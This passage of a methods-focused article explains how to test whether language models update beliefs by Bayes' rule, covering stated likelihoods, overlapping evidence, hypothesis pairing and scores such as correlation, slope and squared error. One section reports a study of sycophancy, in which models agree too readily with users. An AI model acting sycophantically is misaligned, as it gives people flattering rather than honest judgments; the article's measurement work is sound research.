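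The acting model's probabilities are not quite the true likelihoods either. Sobotka and colleagues generated the models' moves at a temperature of zero, so each model always made the move to which it gave the highest probability. Suppose an acting model with only two legal moves gives a bet a probability of 0.60 with an 18 and 0.40 with a 4. At a temperature of zero, it always bets with the 18 and never with the 4, so a bet rules out the 4 completely. But the expected update calculated from the probabilities is only ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. Sampling the moves at a temperature of 1 would remove this discrepancy.

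This choice of likelihoods also gives probes an advantage over verbal answers, because a probe trained on past poker games can learn how the acting model's bets relate to its cards, even if the observing model has never inferred that relationship.

### Likelihoods that the model states

The tester can also ask the model for the likelihoods. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, did this to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily with their users. They asked for the probability of an outcome before and after some evidence. They also asked how probable the evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it did not. Suppose a model answers 60% for the prior, and 50% and 25% for the two likelihoods. The posterior should be

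(0.50 × 0.60) / (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40) = 0.75

If the model answers 70%, its observed update is 0.44 and its expected update is ln 2 = 0.69. The calculation works without a correct answer to the question, so Atwell and colleagues could apply it to moral judgments and cultural norms. They present it as a test of whether a model's posterior follows from its own prior and likelihoods, not as a test of accuracy.

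They also recognised that a user's opinion may be evidence, so a model that moves towards it is not necessarily flattering the user. As a control, they attributed the same opinion to an unnamed third party. If a model would otherwise update too little, pressure from the user can accidentally bring it closer to the Bayesian posterior.

A model's stated likelihoods depend on how the question is worded. In the hospital experiment by Vitali and Banaji, the evidence was that someone had recently performed surgery on a patient, but the likelihood question asked what percentage of doctors or nurses perform surgery, which includes those who haven't operated recently. The ratio is still correct if adding "recently" would reduce both percentages by the same factor, but the tester can avoid this assumption by describing the evidence exactly as the prompt does. The tester also needs to ask the likelihood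 question in a separate conversation, because asking it first changed the models' later answers in that experiment.

Likelihoods are much harder to state when the evidence is a long text. Nobody has a useful intuition about the probability that a web search will return one particular set of articles. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried to avoid this problem while building a system that forecasts the answers to yes-or-no questions. The system searches the web, and at each step a language model writes a new probability and a summary of the evidence so far. Murphy compared this ordinary update with an explicit one, in which a model supplied only the likelihoods and a formula calculated the new probability.

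The direct approach was to ask the model for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in a single question. This produced inflated weights that often had the wrong sign, so that evidence for "yes" counted as evidence for "no". Murphy instead asked the model to assume that the answer was "yes" and rate from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be. A separate question did the same for "no". The weight of the evidence was then

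ln[(score under "yes" + 0.5) / (score under "no" + 0.5)]

Asking for the two scores in separate questions makes it harder for the model to decide which answer the evidence supports and then choose scores to fit. Adding 0.5 to each score prevents a score of zero from producing an infinite weight, and the largest possible weight is ln(10.5/0.5) = 3.04.

These scores are still not probabilities, and Murphy calls them likelihood surrogates. Scores of 8 and 4 give a weight of 0.64, but a text rated 8 for typicality is not necessarily about twice as probable as one rated 4. The weight of a one-point difference also varies greatly along the scale. Scores of 10 and 9 give 0.10, while scores of 1 and 0 give 1.10.

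Murphy replayed the same searches for 80 questions with both kinds of update. The explicit update multiplied the sum of the weights by a factor α and added the result to the starting log-odds. An α below 1 reduces the influence of the evidence, and Murphy reported the α that worked best for each version. The Brier index measures forecast accuracy as 100 × (1 − √mean squared error), so perfect forecasts score 100 and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50.

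| Method | Best α | Brier index |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update by the language model | none | 70.38 |
| Starting probability, with no evidence | 0 | 63.08 |
| Explicit update from the full search results | 0.05 | 63.11 |
| The same, with the search query also given | 0.05 | 63.13 |
| The same, with the query and a summary of earlier evidence | 0.35 | 64.93 |
| The same, with the query and all earlier results in full | 0 | 63.08 |
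| Explicit update from shortened results, with the query, the evidence summary and earlier shortened results | 0.35 | 65.73 |

The best explicit update reduced the mean squared error from 0.136 to 0.117, while the ordinary update reduced it to 0.088, even though the explicit updates had the advantage that Murphy chose α on the same 80 questions. In three of the explicit versions shown, the best α was 0 or 0.05, so the forecasts were most accurate when the weights had little or no effect. The differences among the better explicit versions may be due to chance. For example, with α at 0.35, leaving out the evidence summary raised the mean squared error by 0.0057, with a 95% interval from −0.0122 to 0.0290.

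The ordinary update's higher accuracy suggests that the weights were poor estimates of the likelihood ratios, though it doesn't show that the ordinary update follows Bayes' rule. If a tester used the weights as expected updates, a model that updated well could get a low score. Typicality scores might still show whether a model updates in the right direction, but their scale is too arbitrary to show whether it updates by the right amount.

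*AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for automated scientific discovery, favours explicit updates. In its example, a model had a strong prior belief in a hypothesis and then saw experimental evidence. The model's own posterior was 0.51, as if it had no prior belief. A formula that combined the prior with the model's beliefs based on the evidence alone gave 0.74. This is consistent with Murphy's result, because the formula ensures that the prior is included but is only as accurate as its inputs.

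### Evidence that depends on earlier evidence

When a model receives several pieces of evidence, the likelihood of each must take account of those before it. For two reports, the rule is

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H, E₁)

Suppose a model receives a report that is three times as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false, and then receives an exact copy. Given the first report, the copy is equally probable either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the two together have a ratio of 3. A tester who treats them as independent gets 3 × 3 = 9. If the model starts at even odds, it should finish at a probability of 0.75, but the tester expects 0.90. In natural log odds, the correct update is 1.10 and the tester expects 2.20, so a model that updates perfectly appears to update half as much as it should. If the tester scores the reports separately, the model appears to have ignored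 the copy.

The tester can multiply the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence if the pieces are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, even if they are correlated overall. The opponent's moves, for example, are correlated because a player who has often played A is probably type 2 and will probably play A again. But once the type is fixed, one move contains no information about the next.

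Dependence can also make a correct model appear to over-update. Suppose a bag contains either seven red chips and three blue ones or the reverse, and someone draws two red chips without replacement. The first draw has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or 2.33. The second has a ratio of 3, because the probabilities of drawing red are now 6/9 and 2/9. The correct combined ratio is 7, but a tester who ignored the missing chip would expect 5.4.

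Reports from the same source often overlap without being copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a task in which the overlap is known exactly. Two sources each give three reports about a hidden state with two possible values. Every report has a 65% chance of being correct, so one report alone is worth ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 in log-odds. The prompt states how the reports arise, and Shao and colleagues varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. When all three reports from a source agree, the correct update and the slope that a perfect model would appear to have are as follows:

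| Correlation within a source | Equivalent number of independent reports | Correct update | Apparent slope if the tester counts all three as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes almost half of the evidence. A tester who ignored the correlation might conclude that a model systematically under-updates when the model had handled the overlap correctly.

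Telling the model to count each source only once does not solve the problem. Shao and colleagues instructed models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, which discarded useful evidence and raised the mean squared distance between their answers and the correct posterior by 0.044. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased this distance by about 0.03 when the errors were independent and reduced it by about as much when the reports were copies. A tester should therefore leave the instruction out and account for the overlap between reports when calculating the expected update.

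Murphy intended the factor α partly as a correction for overlapping evidence. In the example of the copied report, an α of 0.5 gives the correct total of 1.10, but it does so by halving the weight of both reports, when the first should have counted in full. The tester must also avoid choosing α to fit the model's answers, because if a model always moves half as far as it should, an α of 0.5 makes its updates look perfect.

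It is better to include the earlier evidence when measuring each likelihood. With text probabilities, the earlier evidence goes between the author's name and the new evidence. Imran and colleagues used one piece of evidence at a time, so the problem did not arise within any of their updates. With counterfactual assignment, the acting model is given the whole public history. When the model states its likelihoods, the prompt should list the earlier evidence and request the probability of the new evidence given it. Murphy's prompt did this by instructing the model to judge only what the new evidence added.

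Sometimes nobody knows how much the evidence overlaps. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of three AI agents that share a model family, a collection of documents or a tool, so their messages may provide much less information than three independent messages would. It also finds signs that models are sensitive to some forms of this dependence, so a smaller response to the later messages may be correct. Using only one message from each such group is safer, unless the tester can state the overlap in the prompt, as Shao and colleagues did.

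## Choosing hypotheses and forming pairs

Each data point in the test consists of the observed and expected updates for one hypothesis pair. A tester can form hundreds of pairs from a single reading of a model's beliefs about twenty hypotheses, and must decide which pairs to use and which hypothesis to put first in each. In an example below, that decision changes the correlation from −1 to +0.95, although the model's answers stay the same.

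### What makes a usable set

The hypotheses should be mutually exclusive. Bayes' rule in odds form also holds for overlapping hypotheses, such as "my favourite author is Jane Austen" and "my favourite author is a woman", but most ways of measuring beliefs do not allow for the overlap. A multiple-choice question forces the model to pick one answer even if both are true. Scaling the answer probabilities to add up to one has a similar effect, because raising the probability of "Jane Austen" then lowers the probability of "a woman". "Favourite author" is a good category because a speaker has only one favourite, whereas "an author I enjoy" is a bad one because a speaker can enjoy several.

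Because the test uses odds, the set of hypotheses can leave some possibilities out. If the tester uses token probabilities, adding a sixth novelist changes none of the existing pairs. But in a multiple-choice question, the sixth novelist becomes part of the prompt and may change the model's other answers. The tester should therefore keep the same options throughout.

Each hypothesis should also be specific enough to determine the probability of the evidence, such as "the opponent plays A with probability 0.28" rather than "the opponent usually plays B". Suppose the vague version covers two equally likely strategies, one that plays A with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.4. The first A then has a likelihood of 0.25, but it makes the second strategy four times as probable as the first, so the likelihood of another A rises to 0.34.

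If the tester uses token probabilities, the names should still have equal lengths. No hypothesis should have a probability near zero, because log-odds magnify small errors there. Each hypothesis is paired with every other, so an error in the probability of one of five novelists affects four of the ten pairs.

The tester should remove hypotheses that are impossible from the start. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) extends the log-likelihood ratio to any number of hypotheses and excludes prior probabilities of zero. It cites Cromwell's rule, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, so a reasoner should not assign one to a hypothesis that is still in question. If logic rules out a hypothesis, the paper recommends redefining the set without it.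 In the poker game of Sobotka and colleagues, a player who holds the 4 knows that no opponent has it, which leaves 19 possible cards. Likewise, a player in The Chameleon who knows the secret word can rule itself out as the chameleon.

Finally, different pieces of evidence should favour different hypotheses. Suppose every piece favours Austen over Dickens, and the tested model becomes more likely to name Austen after any remark about books. Its updates will always go in the right direction, even though it ignores the content of the remarks. Evidence that favours Dickens or neither author would expose this. When Imran and colleagues had GPT-4o write their data, they asked for texts that supported one class (their word for a hypothesis), several, all or none. A text that suits all five novelists equally well is neutral for this test, because its probability cancels in every ratio.

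GPT-4o also labelled each text with the classes it was supposed to support. The BCC does not use these labels, but a tester can compare them with the signs of the expected updates. If a model often gives a text labelled "Austen" a higher probability under Dickens than under Austen, its likelihoods are doubtful even if its updates are coherent.

### The two published designs

Imran and colleagues chose ten categories by hand. Each contains at least five classes, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations, which range from unrelated to closely related to the category. The researchers paired every class with every other class in its category, for every combination of evidence and opening conversation. Five classes form ten pairs, so the design produces at least 10 × 20 × 3 × 10 = 6,000 data points, and the actual total was 6,460. Using both orders of each pair would have produced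 at least 12,000, so each pair evidently appears in only one order. The researchers don't say how they chose which class comes first.

Sobotka and colleagues instead sampled at random from all possible pairs of hypotheses. The hypotheses were the two types of opponent, the 20 cards an opponent might hold, or the four players who might be the chameleon. They combined the updates from many games and calculated a separate correlation for each round.

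Their definition allows a pair to appear in either order and a value to be paired with itself. If every combination is equally likely, self-pairs make up half the sample for two types, a quarter for four players and a twentieth for 20 cards.

Random sampling saves work only if the tester samples before measuring the likelihoods. A single pair of cards then requires two questions to the acting model instead of 20. Once the tester has the likelihoods for all 20 cards, using every pair requires no more questions and avoids the noise from sampling.

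### Why 190 pairs are not 190 results

With K hypotheses there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, ignoring order, but only K − 1 independent log-odds. Twenty cards, for example, form 190 pairs but have only 19 independent log-odds. If a bet raises the log-odds of an 18 against a 10 by 0.6, and those of a 10 against a 4 by 0.5, it must raise those of an 18 against a 4 by 1.1. *Compositional data analysis* (Greenacre, 2021) shows that, for any data made up of K proportions, the log-ratios of any K − 1 pairs that link all the components determine the rest by addition and subtraction.

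For each hypothesis i, let dᵢ be the change in the logarithm of its probability, and let ℓᵢ be the logarithm of its likelihood:

dᵢ = ln P(Hᵢ | E) − ln P(Hᵢ)

ℓᵢ = ln P(E | Hᵢ)

The observed update for hypotheses i and j is dᵢ − dⱼ, and the expected update is ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ. K values of d and K values of ℓ therefore determine the updates for every pair. One value in each list is redundant, because adding the same constant to every d or every ℓ leaves all the differences unchanged. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* describes a model's response to evidence in the same way, with one "potential" for each possible answer, defined up to an added constant.

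The correlation between observed and expected updates has a similar shortcut. Suppose the tester uses every pair from one trial in both orders. Each update then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the average update is zero. Write d̄ and ℓ̄ for the averages of d and ℓ across the hypotheses. The sum of the products of observed and expected updates is

Σᵢ Σⱼ (dᵢ − dⱼ)(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ) = 2K Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)

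The derivation starts by subtracting the averages from d and ℓ, which doesn't change any difference between hypotheses. Multiplying out the left side then gives four terms. The two that combine different hypotheses add up to zero, because deviations from an average do. Each of the other two gives K times the sum on the right.

The sums of squares for the observed and expected updates both contain a factor of 2K, which cancels from the correlation and the update slope. Within one trial, the correlation over all ordered pairs therefore equals the correlation, across the K hypotheses, between the change in log-probability and the log-likelihood.

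Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for three hypotheses and is then given evidence whose likelihoods under them are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Bayes' rule requires posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the model outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood | Reported posterior | Log-likelihood, ℓ | Change in log-probability, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.51 | +0.41 |
| H₂ | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.11 |
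| H₃ | 0.1 | 0.2 | −2.30 | −0.51 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.98 and the slope is 0.50. The six ordered pairs give the same correlation and slope. The model ranked the hypotheses correctly and spaced them in nearly the right proportions, but its updates were only about half as large as they should have been.

Noé and colleagues interpret the correlation geometrically. They represent beliefs about K hypotheses as a point in a space with K − 1 dimensions. Bayes' rule moves this point by a distance and direction that depend only on the likelihoods. The correlation for a single trial is the cosine of the angle between the model's move and the correct one. In the example, the angle is about 11 degrees.

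A correlation of 0.98 from one trial with three hypotheses is weak evidence of coherence, because three points often lie close to a line by chance. With two hypotheses, the correlation for one trial is always 1 or −1 unless one of the updates is zero. The tester therefore needs to combine many trials. If all the trials have the same number of hypotheses, the tester can subtract each trial's averages from its values of d and ℓ and correlate the results across trials, without forming pairs. If the numbers differ, pooling the pairs gives large sets too much influence because of the factor of 2K, and weighting each pair by 1/K corrects this.

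Using only K − 1 pairs is a poor way to remove the redundancy, because the score then depends on which pairs the tester keeps. In the example, even with both orders of each pair included, the correlation is 0.94 when H₂ is paired with each of the other hypotheses and 0.99 when H₃ is.

### Which hypothesis comes first

Reversing a pair changes the sign of both the expected and the observed update. This leaves the squared difference between them unchanged but can completely change the correlation. Suppose a tester runs three trials, each with two hypotheses, and puts the true hypothesis first each time. The expected updates are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and the model's observed updates are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6.

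| Data points | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis first | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Both orders | +0.95 | 0.47 |
| True hypothesis first, plus three self-pairs | +0.90 | 0.45 |
| Both orders, plus any number of self-pairs | +0.95 | 0.47 |

A correlation compares each value with its average. In the first row, the expected updates average 1.0 and the observed updates average 0.5. The strongest evidence produced the smallest update and the weakest produced the largest, so the correlation is −1. The model moved towards the truth every time, but this doesn't affect the correlation.

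Adding the reversed pairs brings the averages of both updates to zero. The data now form one cluster where both updates are positive and a mirror image where both are negative. Most of the variation is between the two clusters, so the correlation mainly reflects whether the model moved in the right direction. A model that always moved by 0.5 towards the favoured hypothesis, however strong the evidence, would have a correlation of 0.99.

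Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The +0.95 shows that the model moves towards the hypothesis the evidence favours, and the −1 shows that it doesn't move further when the evidence is stronger. A tester who reports only one will mislead readers who assume it measures the other thing.

Always putting the favoured hypothesis first removes the information about direction. In the example with three hypotheses, it lowers the correlation from 0.98 to 0.84. Choosing the order at random is safer in a large dataset, where the two signs roughly balance, but unreliable in a small one. If the tester tossed a coin to set the order in each of the three trials above, the correlation would be −1 a quarter of the time and between 0.94 and 0.99 otherwise.

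The observed and expected updates for a self-pair are always zero, whatever the model believes. If both orders of every other pair are present, the average updates are already zero, so self-pairs leave the correlation and slope unchanged. If only one order is present, self-pairs pull the averages towards zero. In the third row of the table, adding three self-pairs changed the correlation from −1 to +0.90.

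There is no reason to include self-pairs, which also make the sample look larger than it is and reduce the average squared error. With two types of opponent, using all four combinations halves that average compared with using only the two real pairs.

The tester should choose a rule for ordering the hypotheses within each pair before seeing the results, and report it with the score. The best default is to use every pair in both orders, without self-pairs, because the score then doesn't depend on the order in which the hypotheses were listed. Random sampling, as in Sobotka and colleagues' design, approximates this rule. The single order that Imran and colleagues used should also give a similar score if the order of the classes was unrelated to which ones the evidence favoured.

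### Resampling whole trials

Counting every pair as a separate result makes the score look much more certain than it is. Suppose a tester uses all four combinations of two types from each of 800 games and finds a correlation of 0.05. A standard significance test on the 3,200 points gives a p-value of about 0.005. With one point per game and the same correlation, the p-value is about 0.16, which is not statistically significant. Sobotka and colleagues used a Wald test to identify rounds with correlations different from zero. In its ordinary form, this test treats all the points as independent.

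With 20 cards the problem is larger. One hundred poker hands provide 19,000 pairs, ignoring order. If those pairs were independent, the standard error for a correlation near zero would be about 0.007. But only 19 log-odds per hand are algebraically independent, or 1,900 in total, so the standard error should be at least about 0.023. It may be higher still, because a model that misreads one bet may misjudge many cards at once, which would correlate the errors in that hand's log-odds.

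The tester can avoid these problems by resampling whole trials, a form of the bootstrap:

1. From the 100 hands, draw 100 at random with replacement, so that some hands appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep every pair from each hand drawn, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

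A trial here means everything that shares a source of error. If the tester combines several rounds of the same game, the whole game is the trial. In Imran and colleagues' design, all 20 pieces of evidence for a given class and opening conversation share one prior reading. If the prior for Shakespeare is too low, all 20 observed updates for Shakespeare are too high. The different opening conversations also use the same classes and evidence, so it is safest to resample whole categories. With only ten categories the interval will be rough, and adding categories would improve it more than adding evidence to the existing ones.

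### Easy and hard pairs

The tester should also calculate the score separately for pairs with large expected updates and pairs with small ones. Large updates dominate the combined correlation because it depends on squares. With both orders of each pair included, a pair with an expected update of 3 contributes as much to the sum of squares as 900 pairs with an expected update of 0.1. A model could therefore get a high overall score while responding almost at random to weak evidence.

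A poker study gives some reason to expect that language models will misjudge the strength of evidence. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B in a two-player game and compared each with two calculated answers, one based only on the cards and one that also took the opponent's actions into account. The model's beliefs were closer to the first, which suggests that it made too little use of the opponent's actions. The difference was small, at 0.014 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, but its 95% interval of 0.011 to 0.017 excludes zero. Scoring strong and weak evidence separately can show whether a model neglects one or both, which an average distance cannot.

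The tester should sort the pairs into "easy" and "hard" groups by the size of the expected update, ignoring its sign, and set the boundary between the groups in advance. Sorting by the observed update would put pairs into the "easy" group because the model happened to react strongly to them. If the hypotheses are cards an opponent might hold, the tester could instead sort by the distance between their ranks, so that 18 against 4 is easy and 18 against 17 is hard. This is simple to set in advance, but an opponent who bluffs may bet in much the same way with an 18 and a 4, so the expected update for that "easy" pair may be small.

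The correlation can be lower for hard pairs even if the model handles them just as well. Suppose a model always moves half as far as it should, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the expected updates have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 0.96. If they have a standard deviation of 0.2, it is only 0.32. The slope of the model's updates against the expected updates is 0.5 in both cases, so the tester should compare slopes, with confidence intervals from resampled trials. If the slope is much lower for hard pairs, the model responds less to weak evidence than its response to strong evidence would predict.

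## Scoring the match: correlation, slope and error

Each row of the data pairs an expected update with an observed one. A model may update too little, by erratic amounts or in the wrong direction, and no single score detects all of these failures. The choice of score matters so much that Imran and colleagues reversed their main conclusion when they changed theirs.

### The scores

Let x be the expected update in a row and y the observed update, with averages x̄ and ȳ. The variance, Var(x), is the average of (x − x̄)², and the standard deviation, SD(x), is its square root. The covariance, Cov(x, y), is the average of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ).

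The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the two updates:

BCC = Cov(x, y) / [SD(x) × SD(y)]

It runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, however steep or flat.

The update slope is the slope of the line that best predicts the observed update from the expected one:

Update slope = Cov(x, y) / Var(x)

A model that follows Bayes' rule has a slope of 1. A slope of 0.5 means that each extra unit of evidence shifts the model's belief by half a unit on average.

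The Bayesian Coherence Error is the mean squared difference:

BCE = average of (x − y)²

A Bayesian scores 0, and there is no upper limit.

Direction agreement is the share of rows in which x and y have the same sign. A model that updated in a random direction would score about 50%. Rows with an expected update of zero have no right direction, so the tester should leave them out.

Imran and colleagues reported all four of these. A fifth score comes from medical and laboratory statistics, where people often need to know whether two instruments give the same reading. Lawrence Lin proposed it in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989):

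Concordance = 2 Cov(x, y) / [Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

The concordance coefficient measures how closely the points follow the 45-degree line through the origin, where the observed belief update equals the expected one. It also ranges from −1 to 1, and according to NCSS's *Lins Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, it can never exceed the absolute value of the Pearson correlation.

### Two models on the same data

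Suppose a tester gives two models the same six pieces of evidence. Model A always makes exactly a quarter of the required update. Model B's updates are about the right size overall, but individual ones are off by up to 0.8.

| Expected update | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Model B | −1.2 | −1.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

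If both models start at even odds, the last piece of evidence should raise their probability to 0.88. Model A reaches 0.62 and Model B reaches 0.94.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Perfect Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCC | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Update slope | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BCE | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Concordance | 0.47 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Direction agreement | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Model A is better by correlation, Model B is better by slope, error and concordance, and direction agreement cannot separate them. The disagreement is easier to understand after splitting the error into parts:

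BCE = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (1 − slope)² × Var(x) + (1 − BCC²) × Var(y)

The first term is a constant shift, which is zero if the tester uses every pair in both orders. The middle term is the error from responding too weakly or too strongly. The last is the scatter around the fitted line, the only one of the three that the BCC depends on. Model A's error is all in the middle term, 0.75² × 1.75 = 0.98, while Model B's is all in the last, (1 − 0.80) × 2.18 = 0.43.

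Which model is better depends on what the tester wants to know. Model A distinguishes weak from strong evidence perfectly, and anyone who knew that its updates were a quarter of the right size could multiply them by four and get the Bayesian answer every time. No such correction exists for Model B, but its probabilities are much better for someone who has to use them uncorrected.

### How one study reached two opposite results

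In an early version of their study, Imran and colleagues scored models with the BCE. They had expected larger and more capable models to be more coherent, but reported the opposite. In a summary of that version, they suggested that one cause might be the "reversal curse", the tendency of models that have learned "A is B" to fail at "B is A". They also suggested that training might teach models shortcuts instead of consistent probabilities, or that token probabilities might be a poor measure of belief.

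The published version used the BCC and reported that larger models are more coherent. Imran and colleagues explain the change in an appendix, using the example of a model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability, whatever the text before it. "Social observers." is then equally probable after Austen and after Shakespeare, so the expected update is zero. The evidence does not change the odds between the two authors either, so the observed update is also zero. The BCE is therefore 0, a perfect score, even though the model has learned nothing.

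A model's output does not have to be uniform for its expected and observed updates to be zero. A simple table of word frequencies that ignores all earlier text would give the same result. The table treats a person's favourite author and reading tastes as unrelated, so its zero updates are perfectly coherent, but it is useless for studying how a model responds to evidence. The BCC is undefined for these models because its formula divides zero by zero.

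Temperature causes a milder version of the same problem. Doubling the temperature halves the observed update for two single-token names. It only roughly halves the expected update, because that update compares the same words after two different texts. If both updates halve, every difference between them halves too, and the BCE falls to a quarter. More generally, the BCE is divided by the square of the temperature. At a temperature of 2, Model A's error would drop from 0.98 to about 0.25, while its correlation, slope and concordance would stay the same. The scaling is rougher when names and evidence have several tokens, because the temperature acts on each token separately. When Imran and colleagues varied the temperature, the BCC was much more stable than the BCE.

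A larger model can have a higher correlation and a higher error at once. Suppose a small model's expected updates have a standard deviation of 1, its BCC is 0.60 and its slope is 0.30. A large model draws sharper distinctions, so its expected updates have a standard deviation of 2, with a BCC of 0.75 and a slope of 0.50. The large model is closer to Bayesian in both correlation and slope, but its BCE is 1.78 against 0.65 because its expected updates are larger. Concordance adjusts for this by dividing by the variances, and is 0.69 for the large model and 0.48 for the small one.

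Imran and colleagues used similar reasoning to question an older result. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found GPT-4 no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, and blamed the reversal curse. Imran and colleagues replied that the reversal curse should also have produced a negative trend in their own results. They suspected instead that an error-based score had penalised the more confident model. Their argument is plausible but not conclusive, because the reversal curse could lower every model's BCC even if BCC still rose with model size.

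The case against the BCE also depends on the tested model supplying its own likelihoods. The BCE is a good score when the prompt states them, as in the example with two types of opponent. The expected update there is −0.81 after an A and +0.67 after a B, whatever the model outputs. A model with uniform output would have a BCE of about 0.55 if A and B were equally common, and could not lower it by making its output vague. Raising the temperature would shrink the observed updates but not the expected ones, which would improve the score of a model that over-updates and worsen the score of one that under-updates.

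### What the correlation leaves out

The BCC's insensitivity to scale is also its main weakness. Multiplying all of a model's observed updates by the same positive number leaves the BCC unchanged, so a model whose updates were all a thousandth of the correct size, or a thousand times too large, could still score 1.00. A higher BCC therefore doesn't show that one model's updates are closer to the correct size than another's.

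The slope does not fill this gap on its own, because it mixes size with correlation:

Update slope = BCC × SD(y) / SD(x)

In the poker study by Ilanyan and Jain, the updates of Llama-3.1-70B had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the Bayesian ones and were three to six times too large. If the standard deviations differed by the same factor, the slope would have been between 0.18 and 0.36. Someone who saw only the slope would conclude that the model was too cautious, even though its updates were too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence. The ratio SD(y)/SD(x) shows how widely a model's updates vary compared with the Bayesian ones. It is 0.25 for Model A and 1.12 for Model B.

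Concordance combines the two kinds of failure. The manual of the statistics program MedCalc describes it as the Pearson correlation multiplied by a correction factor, which measures how far the best-fit line is from the 45-degree line. For Model A this is 1.00 × 0.47, and for Model B it is 0.90 × 0.99. If x and y both average zero, a reader can also calculate it from published values of the other two scores:

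Concordance = 2 × slope / [1 + (slope/BCC)²]

Concordance combines several properties into one number, so very different models can get the same score. A model whose updates had the right spread but a correlation of only 0.47 would have the same concordance as Model A. MedCalc also repeats a scale on which anything below 0.90 is "poor" agreement. A tester should not adopt that scale for language models, because measurement noise alone can put a perfectly Bayesian model below 0.90.

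### Noise in the expected update

So far x has been the true log-likelihood ratio. In practice the tester often has to estimate it, and the estimates can be as bad as the inflated ones Murphy got by asking a model directly. If every estimate is twice as large as it should be, the slope halves and the correlation stays the same. Random noise in the estimates also lowers the slope, even when they are right on average.

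Suppose the true log-likelihood ratios have a variance of 1 and the model is a perfect updater, so its observed updates equal them. The tester measures each ratio with an independent random error that has a variance of 0.5. The measured ratios then have a variance of 1.5, while their covariance with the observed updates is still 1:

Update slope = 1/1.5 = 0.67

BCC = 1/√1.5 = 0.82

The model appears to make only two thirds of each required update because noise has usually inflated the largest measured ratios. The model responds to the true ratios, which are smaller, so its updates look too small. The noise also worsens the other scores. Concordance is 0.80, and if both the ratios and the errors are normally distributed, the model appears to move in the wrong direction about one time in five.

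Adding an independent error with a variance of 0.5 to y as well would cut the correlation to 0.67 but leave the slope unchanged. A low slope can therefore come from a model that under-updates or from poorly measured likelihoods.

This could explain part of the under-updating that Imran and colleagues found, where every model's slope was below 1. They sorted the data into ten groups by the probability of the evidence text and found lower slopes where the text was less probable. They suggest that the models under-updated because the evidence was much less probable than the authors' names. Noise would produce a similar pattern, because the least probable texts are usually long, and long texts have the noisiest likelihood ratios.

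There are several ways to check how much of a low slope is due to noise.

The quickest check uses numbers the tester already has. If the errors in x and y are independent of each other and of the true ratios, the true slope lies between the measured slope and the measured slope divided by BCC². In the example with noise only in x, the upper limit is 0.67/0.67 = 1, which is the true slope. For Llama 3.1 8B, Imran and colleagues report a BCC of 0.739 and a slope of 0.457, so the upper limit is 0.457/0.546 = 0.84. The upper limit is between 0.74 and 0.93 for eight of the ten models in their table, so noise of this kind could account for most of their shortfall from 1, but not all of it. For the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models, the limit is above 1, so the check cannot rule out that they update by the right amount.

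The assumption of independence is doubtful when one model supplies both numbers. For instance, a strong association between the word "social" and Austen may distort the likelihood and the posterior in the same direction, which would hide noise. The upper limit is also an estimate, so it needs an interval, which the tester can calculate by resampling trials.

A better check is to measure each likelihood ratio twice, with two wordings of the same prompt. Call the results x₁ and x₂. If their errors are independent, the noise cancels in

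Corrected slope = Cov(x₂, y) / Cov(x₂, x₁)

For the perfect updater above, both covariances are 1, so the corrected slope is 1. Statisticians call x₂ an instrument. The two wordings should differ substantially, because an error they share will not cancel.

The tester can also give the same model a task whose prompt states the likelihoods. If the slope is near 1 on that task but well below 1 when the likelihoods come from the model's text probabilities, errors in measuring the likelihoods probably explain the low slope, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

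### Separate weights for the prior and the evidence

All the scores above begin by subtracting the prior log-odds from the posterior log-odds. This assumes that the model carries its prior over in full, and a model may not. Economists who study belief updating in people usually avoid the assumption by using a regression that David Grether introduced in 1980:

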